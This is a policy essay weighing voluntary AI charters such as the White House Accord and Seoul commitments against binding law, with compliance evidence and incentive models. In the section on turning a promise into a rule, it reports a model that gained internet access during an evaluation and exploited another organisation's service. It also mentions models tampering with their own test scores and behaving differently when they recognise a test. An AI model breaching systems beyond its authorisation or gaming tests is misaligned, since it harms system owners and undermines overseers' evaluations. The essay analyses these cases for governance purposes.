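Organisations in any country can adopt a charter because it is not tied to a jurisdiction. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, notes that soft law can bring global companies into governance when there is a greater need for it. Companies cannot make treaties or pass statutes, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes soft law as the only instrument directly available to them for regulating their dealings with one another. No single legislature could have imposed the Seoul commitments on all sixteen companies that made them, which came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia and included China's Zhipu AI.

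However, a charter applies only to those who agree to it. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American, and on the day they signed, President Trump told reporters that he did not want to cooperate too much with China on AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A law can apply to foreign companies without their agreement. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any that put their models on the European market.

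### Agreement among parties who would refuse a law

Some parties will sign a charter but would oppose a statute with the same content. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes soft law as the better fit when parties need to act quickly in a crisis, lack the consensus for hard law, or gain so much from cooperating that their agreement is "self-enforcing".

Driving on the right is a self-enforcing rule, because once everyone else does it, nobody gains by driving on the left. An agreement to test AI models for safety may not be. Suppose two developers could each test a new model for an extra month. Neither falls behind if both do it, but if only one does, its rival releases first and wins customers. Each company is then tempted to skip the month whatever the other does, and a joint promise to test does not remove the temptation. A fine larger than the profit from releasing early would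 remove it, and a large enough loss of reputation might too.

The White House Accord shows what a charter can achieve. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Trump had promised that day never to "stifle" the technology, yet he signed a plan for audits and board oversight. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord is meant to balance regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

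The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also welcomed the Accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI and "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato is open to a federal law, and objects mainly to having a different law in each state. Four days earlier, Londono (2026) had argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a piece on a framework proposed by Senator Cantwell, that a federal AI framework could benefit consumers and industry. It would have to be a single statute that displaced state laws (preemption), because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

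Critics of the Accord think the companies agreed to it because it committed them to little. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in it, or had previously promised to. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues, however, that the Accord could work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backed it up.

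Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects the whole approach. He says "the only way" to reduce the risks to Americans is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. In his view, competition pushes developers towards those decisions, and the public bears the harm. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedies are to make the company pay for the damage (liability) or to forbid the conduct (regulation).

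Some of the evidence fits his diagnosis. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

"The only way" is too strong for soft law in general. The leading academic journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they have followed agreed standards, which Marchant considers a powerful incentive. It works because scientists need to publish, whereas AI companies don't depend on journals in the same way. OpenAI provided another counterexample when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord was signed, although no American statute required it to. But OpenAI had faced a summer of bad publicity and had lawsuits to consider, so its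 decision is weak evidence that companies would show the same restraint under less pressure.

Pascal's third remedy is the hardest to deliver through national law. An American statute could bind all six signatories equally, which would reduce the pressure they put on each other. It would do much less about competition with Chinese developers, which Trump describes as a race with no "second place". Supporters of self-regulation can reply that a strict American law would slow only one side. That is a reason to seek an international agreement, but it does not make a voluntary American agreement more effective.

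### The cost of correcting a mistake

SB 53 identifies frontier developers by the amount of computation they use in training. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so increasingly powerful models fall below a fixed threshold. A company can correct its own charter in an afternoon, but a legislature that has written the number into a statute has to pass another one to change it, which gives opponents another chance to weaken the rest of the law.

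But lawmakers can also leave technical details to regulators, who can update them more easily. The Tony Blair Institute advised keeping thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely out of primary legislation and delegating them to authorities with enough expertise. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the EU's AI Act already works this way. The Commission can update the computing threshold through a "delegated act" without taking a new law through the full Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide mechanism for pausing large training runs, so supporters of soft law are not the only ones who want adjustable rules.

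Because a charter is easy to revise, a company can weaken it as quickly as improve it, and is most likely to want to do so when keeping a promise becomes expensive. The Seoul signatories promised to give reasons for changing their approaches, but they do not need anyone's permission to change them.

### Do charters lead to law or delay it?

The last argument for charters is that they prepare the way for legislation. Marchant describes soft law as a phase that sometimes "hardens" into regulation once people have tested it in practice. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) calls such documents "proto-statutes". They familiarize companies with future duties and help train the lawyers, auditors and standards engineers whom a regulator will later need. This works only if the country's institutions can turn the guidance into law.

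According to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), organisations have in many cases used their internal guidance on AI to argue that hard law was unnecessary. Marchant describes much the same motive more favourably. He thinks soft law for self-driving cars could work because companies want to keep governments from moving on to formal regulation. On this view, companies keep a charter's promises partly because of the threat of law, so they have less reason to keep them if signing the charter removes that threat.

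The European Union and the United Kingdom are roughly comparable, since both chose soft law in April 2018. The European Commission disappointed many members of the European Parliament by proposing guidelines instead of regulation, but said it would review the legal framework if necessary. A House of Lords committee called AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage". It had heard that detailed laws could be almost out of date by the time they were passed. It recommended an ethical code that might later become the basis for a statute.

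Six years later, the EU had the AI Act. In 2024 the British government was drafting a bill that would reportedly make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, but in 2026 Schwab and colleagues found no binding British provision that placed a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that adopting a code first does not determine whether a law follows. Much depends on whether a government with the power to legislate still wants to.

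California has become a better example of hardening than it was when Marchant cited it in 2019. The resolution he cited expressed the legislature's support for the Asilomar principles but created no duties for developers. Seven years after that resolution, SB 53 imposed duties on large developers, including a requirement to publish safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had already promised to do. A company that already has a framework has less to lose from a law that requires one.

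Marchant cites the long absence of an American law specific to nanotechnology as evidence that legislatures move slowly. The absence could also mean that voluntary programmes removed the pressure to legislate, or that general laws on chemicals and product safety were good enough. Claims that soft law delays legislation are difficult to prove because nobody can observe what law would have passed without it.

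Whether a charter can help depends partly on why there was no law when it was written. If legislators are willing to act but do not yet know what to require, a charter can help them decide by producing evidence, provided that developers publish what they find. If people with the power to stop a law oppose it, more evidence does little unless it changes their minds or voters replace them.

The EU's choice in 2018 was mainly of the first kind. The Accord looks much more like the second, although Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave reporters reasons of both kinds, saying that advances in technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". His first reason is less convincing because some states have already written frontier AI laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety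 Laws* (2026), published almost four weeks before the Accord, the lead sponsors of three such laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot". The American commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, but three years later the federal government obtained another set of promises instead of regulation.

Even if the Accord leads to a federal statute, developers' duties could become weaker overall. A statute that made the Accord's four layers of control compulsory would bind companies more firmly than the Accord does. But if it also displaced state law, as Cato would like, it could remove California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

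### When the arguments hold

Each argument depends on facts that vary from one risk to another.

| Argument | Holds when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Signatories change their conduct at once and a law is years away | The charter needs long follow-up work, or a law already exists |
| Ignorance | Developers publish what they try and how it turns out | Results stay private, or one failure would be catastrophic |
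| Reach | The main developers in several countries join | An important rival stays out |
| Agreement | Each party is better off keeping the promise if the others do | Breaking it gives a company a profitable lead |
| Norm-building | Lawmakers are willing and can reuse the charter's clauses | Signatories use the charter to argue against legislation |
| Easy correction | Revisions are public and outsiders can contest them | A company can drop a promise when it becomes costly |

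Incentives matter most for the argument from agreement. Marchant thinks guidelines work best when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making its products compatible with others or improving its reputation. A common format for labelling AI-generated images could spread for such reasons. He expects much more difficulty with guidelines that reduce profits, which would include a promise to withhold a lucrative model.

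Reputation motivates a company only if outsiders can see what it does. Customers can check whether a chatbot tells them it is a machine, but they cannot see how a developer isolates an unreleased model during a test. The incidents of 2026 happened out of public view. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI experiments had gone wrong.

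The arguments about ignorance and correction depend most on whether the harm is reversible, because both assume that people can learn from a failure and do better next time. That assumption is reasonable for a confusing privacy notice, but not for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Liability, the first of Pascal's remedies, also comes too late for a catastrophe on that scale, so the case for law there is mainly for duties that apply before a developer trains or releases a model.

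## Are the principles precise enough to follow or to judge anyone by?

A charter can guide a developer only if the developer's staff can tell which conduct complies with it. Outsiders must be able to tell too before they can fairly accuse the developer of breaking it. Critics have argued since at least 2019 that most AI principles are too vague for either purpose.

### Shared words, different meanings

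The best-known evidence comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who surveyed the charters to find out whether the world was converging on a single idea of ethical AI. In a scoping review, a survey that maps what exists on a question, they found 84 documents containing principles or guidelines, including the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, company codes, government papers and reports by campaigners. They grouped related words under broader headings and ended up with eleven principles.

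| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the words grouped under it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Equality, non-bias, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
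| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five each appear in more than half. However, organisations often mean different things by the same word. Those that call for transparency want developers to disclose very different things, including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits, while technical solutions come mostly from companies. Few documents define responsibility, and those that assign it name developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". The intended beneficiaries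 of AI range from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".

Some of the principles also conflict. Removing bias from a system may require larger and more diverse datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear view on which principle should take priority in such cases or who should oversee the result.

This is slightly weaker evidence of vagueness than it looks, because two companies can use "fairness" in different senses without either charter being unclear to its readers. The number of terms that the documents leave undefined, including dignity and often privacy, is better evidence. The documents also agree less than the counts suggest, because the headings are so broad. A promise of unbiased data and a promise of a right to appeal both count towards "justice and fairness".

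### Why vague principles work better in medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why the wording is so general. People use AI in such different settings that a text they can all accept has to be very abstract. It relies on words such as "fair" and "dignity", which philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Their meaning depends on a person's political and philosophical beliefs, and reasonable people can keep disagreeing about it. One employer might call a hiring system fair if it treats equally qualified applicants alike, and another might call it fair only if it selects the same share of applicants from each ethnic group. Both could sign the same charter and believe they were keeping it.

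Someone has to turn a principle into a general norm, and the norm into a requirement for a particular system. Mittelstadt argues that each stage involves a new choice of values, which needs its own justification. People who agreed on the principle have not necessarily agreed to the requirement.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives an example of how much can depend on such a choice. A company that wants software to pick out good employees from job applications first has to define "good". One possible definition is "rarely late for work". Poorer people who live far from the city centre are late more often, because of traffic and unreliable public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from the centre, software using this definition will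 put them at a disadvantage even if they are better at the job. Many people who agree that a company should hire good employees would object to measuring them this way.

The most common AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Those are no more precise than the AI versions, yet doctors have worked with them for decades. Mittelstadt attributes this to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

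1. Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty. Companies and their employees owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and now gives detailed opinions on a great many practices. Abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new standards for research.
3. Medicine has proven ways of translating principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. Clinicians rarely consult the principles directly, because hospital policies already take account of them.
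4. Legal and professional bodies can hold a negligent doctor to account.

The comparison supports Abbott and colleagues' point that vague wording can work where an institution can interpret it. Mittelstadt acknowledges that the approach based on principles would have succeeded if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to the people AI affects.

His point about abstraction applies less to charters for frontier developers. These companies are few and do similar work, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft, so a charter for them can be more specific. The G7's Hiroshima code already is, at least in its explanatory text.

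Luke Munn, who studies digital culture, went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). Munn calls AI principles meaningless because their terms are contested or incoherent, isolated because the technology industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that disregards them. Only the first complaint is about wording. Munn also thinks that principles do harm by diverting money and people from more effective work.

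*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), which cites both Mittelstadt and Munn, describes ethicists, regulators and practitioners as increasingly disenchanted with high-level principles, after a series of AI scandals followed the publication of well-marketed guidelines. The scandals show that guidelines are not sufficient, but the guidelines may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many scandals there would have been without them.

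Munn would put more effort into auditing, among other things. But an auditor needs a statement of what a system is supposed to do, so auditing also depends on someone making broad aims specific enough to check.

### Does reading a code change anyone's decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions software developers make. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society whose code covers computing in general. Mittelstadt describes such codes as short, theoretical and lacking in grounded advice, so the ACM's code is a reasonable stand-in for an AI charter.

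The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect.

This is too little evidence to conclude that codes have almost no effect on technology professionals, as Thilo Hagendorff's widely cited *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) does. When 168 people are split evenly into two groups and answer a yes-or-no question, a real difference must be at least about 20 percentage points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Combining eleven scenarios makes the comparison more sensitive, but researchers would probably still have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in fifty.

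The scenarios were also hypothetical, and participants risked nothing by their answers. A developer who refuses to release an unsafe product may lose a bonus or a job, so a code might have even less influence at work. But a company that adopts a charter can build it into its procedures, for example by requiring a safety review before release. Its employees then follow the procedure whether or not they remember the charter, and an experiment on individual readers cannot detect this effect.

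The study also leaves open whether vagueness was to blame, because it did not compare the ACM code with a more precise one. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic later made a comparison of that kind, with AI models as the readers, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained chatbots on feedback from another model, which judged the chatbots' answers against written principles. A single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was enough to make the largest models generally harmless and to stop them expressing a desire for power. More detailed lists of principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

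This result is encouraging for codes addressed to models, such as Microsoft's draft, because it suggests that a vague instruction can work when the reader already has a good idea of what people usually mean by it. The experiment is weak evidence about companies, which may understand a principle and still have a financial reason to interpret it narrowly.

### Broad duties in binding law

Binding law also uses broad wording, in newer rules as well as in old statutes like the Sherman Act. Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British banks partly through eleven short principles, one of which required them to treat customers fairly. Banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers could never have made a claim.

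The FSA told the banks to judge complaints against its broad principles as well as its detailed sales rules. The banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the regulator could not use general principles to add to the specific rules. In 2011 the High Court rejected the challenge, and the banks eventually paid more than £30 billion in compensation. The broad duty was useful because the people who drafted the sales rules had not foreseen every way of selling a bad policy. Enforcing it required a regulator to apply the principle and a court to uphold the regulator's interpretation.

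This is principle-based regulation, binding law whose duties are broad aims that a regulator interprets and enforces. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how far it would suit frontier AI. The paper contrasts a broad duty to make systems "safe and secure" with a requirement to test every model for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol.

In their account, rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which conduct would best serve its aim. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two, and the best position can differ from one requirement to the next. For each one, policymakers have to decide how specific it should be and whether the legislature, a regulator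 or the developer should fill in the detail.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with three measures:

1. Require developers by law to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, with rules for the few matters that are already ready for them.
2. Make sure that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply.
3. Urgently build up regulators' expertise and resources.

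They expect the system to become more rule-based over time. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, and they accept that anyone who rejects these might reasonably prefer more rules from the start:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
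- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The first, second and fifth assumptions should become less true as researchers learn more and regulators gain experience. It would make sense to replace principles with rules one requirement at a time, starting with the risks that people understand best. The fourth assumption, unlike the rest, counts against principles, because a developer with an incentive to cut corners will use any discretion a principle leaves it. This is why the recommendation depends so heavily on close oversight. A government that adopted only the first measure would have a law, but developers would still interpret their own duties,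 much as they do under a charter.

Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that for such a system to work, the regulator and the companies need a shared understanding of the principles, which they build through guidance and regular discussion. They also need to trust each other to some extent. Companies have to believe that the regulator will act predictably and will not punish a reasonable interpretation made in good faith, and the regulator has to believe that companies are trying to achieve the aim.

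Enforcement is the most delicate of Black's conditions. A principle becomes meaningless if the regulator never enforces it, but a regulator that punishes too readily frightens companies into demanding detailed rules or treating every piece of informal guidance as a rule, and the principles lose their flexibility.

The 2008 financial crisis damaged confidence in the British system. Hector Sants, then head of the FSA, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

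Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. There are so few developers that a regulator could get to know each one well. Trust is harder to justify after the incidents of 2026, particularly given the report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about security. The White House Accord does not create a regulator with whom the companies could develop a shared understanding.

### Turning one promise into a rule

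The Accord's signatories promised controls to stop their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". This is a good candidate for a rule because developers have now seen models do this several times. But "unintended" is difficult to apply because the promise does not specify whose intentions count.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays a report that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because an outside company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. The model then found and exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service.

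In an evaluation like this, a developer may want its model to hack, but only inside the test. The access was unintended if we go by the intentions of either Meta or the service's owner. But if the model was told to find and exploit weaknesses, somebody could argue that it did what its testers intended, just in the wrong place. On one reading, the promise also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank intends the break-in.

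A drafter could remove most of this ambiguity in seven steps. The wording and numbers below are illustrative, except for the computing threshold and the 15-day deadline, which come from California's SB 53.

| Step | Possible wording | Gain in certainty | Loss in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, released or not, including copies that contractors run | Anyone with the training records can tell whether the rule applies | Smaller models that can hack equally well |
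| The technical system | Any computer, network or account outside the model's assigned environment, whoever owns it | The developer's own servers clearly count | Tampering inside the environment, such as a model changing its own test score |
| "Unintended" | Access beyond public web pages that no written authorisation from the system's owner, dated before the run, permits | A document replaces an inquiry into what people had in mind | Harmful use of access that the owner did authorise |
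| The test | Before release, an outside evaluator gives the model tasks with forbidden decoy systems within reach | Another evaluator can repeat the test | Systems and situations unlike the decoys |
| The threshold | The model enters no decoy in 3,000 runs | The model either passes or fails | Rare failures, and differences in how serious they are |
| The deadline | The developer reports any real breach within 15 days of discovering it | Everyone knows when a report is late | Breaches that the developer never discovers |
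| The judge | A regulator decides, and the developer can appeal to a court | The developer cannot decide its own case | Dangerous conduct that the text does not mention |

The finished rule might read:

> A developer must prevent a covered model from entering any system outside its environment without the owner's prior written authorisation. The developer may release the model only if an outside evaluator has run it 3,000 times with forbidden systems within reach and the model has entered none of them. The developer must report any unauthorised entry to the regulator within 15 days of discovering it.

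The first sentence has to apply at all times, because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and a test before release would have come too late to prevent them. If the model was above the computing threshold and the service's owner had not agreed, Meta would have broken the rule, and Irregular's mistake would not excuse it. Some people would think this too harsh on a developer that had chosen a competent contractor and checked its work. The drafter could add an exception for developers who took "reasonable care", but a court would then have to decide what was reasonable, which would bring back some of the vagueness.

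The threshold is less demanding than it sounds. If a model's true chance of entering a forbidden system is *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no entries in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day could still enter forbidden systems up to about 1,000 times daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Both estimates assume that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

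Companies could also weaken the requirement for written authorisation by signing broad contracts that permit a model to enter "any system needed to complete the task". Almost nothing would then be unauthorised. The drafter could require each authorisation to name the systems involved, which would be easy for a security test on five machines but impractical for an agent that books travel or buys supplies through hundreds of services.

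A regulator can limit these losses by keeping the broad principle in force alongside the rule, as the FSA did. Suppose a model passed all 3,000 runs, but the developer's staff knew that it broke into systems of a kind the decoys did not represent. Releasing the model would satisfy the test but breach the principle. The regulator would have to explain why the principle covered the case, and would probably take longer to decide than under the rule, but the developer could not use the test result as a complete defence.

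The Accord's six signatories are due to set control standards in January, which could settle most of these definitions without legislation. The companies could also agree to let an outside evaluator apply the standards. But under the Accord alone, any of the six could still change its standard after a bad result.

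## Do developers keep promises that no one can enforce?

Even a precise promise gives little assurance if the company that made it profits from breaking it. Adding numbers to the earlier example of two developers tempted to skip a month of safety tests can show how large a penalty would stop them.

In this example, developers A and B have each promised to test every new model for the extra month before release. The payoffs below are invented, and each unit might stand for $100 million in profit.

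| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 0, B earns 9 |
| **A skips the tests** | A earns 9, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If both developers skip the tests, neither gets a head start and costly accidents are more common, so each earns only 4, instead of the 6 they would each earn if both tested. But A earns more by skipping, whatever B does. If B tests, A earns 9 instead of 6, and if B skips, A earns 4 instead of nothing. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

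A penalty can give developers a reason to keep the promise. Suppose somebody detects a breach with probability *p*, and the developer then loses *F*. Against a rival that tests, skipping the tests earns 9 − *pF* on average, so keeping the promise earns at least as much when *pF* is 3 or more. The loss must therefore be at least 3 if every breach is detected, 6 if half are, and 30 if only one in ten is. A loss of 30 is five times what a developer earns from an honest release.

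A developer that expects its rival to skip testing needs a stronger deterrent, because it would earn nothing by testing alone. The expected penalty, *pF*, then has to be at least 4. When it is between 3 and 4, each developer keeps its promise if it trusts the other to do so, and breaks it otherwise. A charter could help in that range without adding to the penalty, because a public promise gives each developer some reason to expect the other to test.

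*F* does not have to be a fine. It could be the customers, staff or investors that a company loses when people learn what it did. Rivals can also punish each other. Suppose A and B face the same choice with every new model, and each will stop testing for good if it catches the other skipping. A developer whose breach comes to light gains 3 on one release and loses 2 on every later one. Let *δ* be the value it places on a payoff from its next release, relative to the same payoff now. Restraint is then stable if

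*δ* ≥ 3 / (3 + 2*p*)

*δ* must be at least 0.6 if the rival detects every breach, 0.75 if it detects half of them, and about 0.94 if it detects one in ten. So reputation works best between companies that can observe each other and expect to compete for a long time. It works badly if a developer is running out of money or believes its next model could put it permanently ahead.

If real developers respond to incentives like these, they will probably mostly keep promises that are easy to keep, visible or good for business, and neglect those that are demanding and hard to observe.

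### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House assigned no one to check whether the companies kept their promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the words required, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They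 agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
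|---|---:|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

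The commitment on model weights has two figures because Wang and colleagues give the data company Palantir zero on it in one place and full marks in another. Its average is the lowest with either score. The highest average is inflated because half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies passed by default. The eight that do make such models still averaged 84 percent.

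Much of this fits the companies' incentives. All sixteen published descriptions of their models' capabilities, which are also good advertising. Protecting model weights is expensive, and customers cannot see whether a company does it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government, and only those two had tested for every type of risk listed in the commitments.

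However, a study like this would give companies low scores for promises they kept but didn't disclose keeping. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. A zero for security could mean that a company protects its weights poorly, or that it protects them well but doesn't say so. Some disclosure is possible, since at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators.

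Other features of the method probably raised the scores. When a commitment was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The automated search also covered everything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first of them signed, so a company could score points for things it was doing anyway.

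The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, so the head start is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may have helped, but the Forum's members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to work on safety and write about it.

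### Who published a safety framework

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because the main one was to publish a document. According to the UK government's announcement, each of the sixteen signatories would publish a safety framework that set out how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". A company that could not keep a model's risks below that level would not develop or deploy the model. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) put the deadline for the thresholds in early 2025, when France was due to host the next summit.

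Four more companies joined later, which brought the total to twenty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of what they have published. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they fall into three groups:

- Twelve have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Two have published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
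- Six have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The first group includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, along with Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. The total then stopped rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assessed twelve frameworks, and researchers who counted again after February 2026 also found twelve.

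Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, so *p*, the chance of detecting a broken promise, is close to 1 here. Eight of the twenty companies still fell short. Easy detection does little to make companies keep a promise if breaking it has no consequences, and none of the eight seems to have lost much.

The companies also promised to do more than publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the frameworks typically cover how a developer will test for severe risks, secure its model weights, restrict what released models can do and hold its own staff to account.

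Just after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the frameworks against the full text of the promise. It concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The test is strict because a company that missed one part fails it, just as a company that published nothing does.

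At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), citing Politico, reports that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. Such access can delay a release and exposes an unreleased model to outsiders, so it is a greater burden on a company than producing a document.

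From 2026 onwards, researchers will find it harder to isolate the effect of the Seoul promises. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a new framework may show only that a company is obeying the law.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking its promises by rewriting them. The clearest example is Anthropic, which published the first safety framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

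The policy consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous, for example by substantially helping someone to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, which it named an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2023) committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In a footnote, it added that it would not treat the dangers of other companies' models as an excuse for its own, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom".

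Anthropic's statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described this promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

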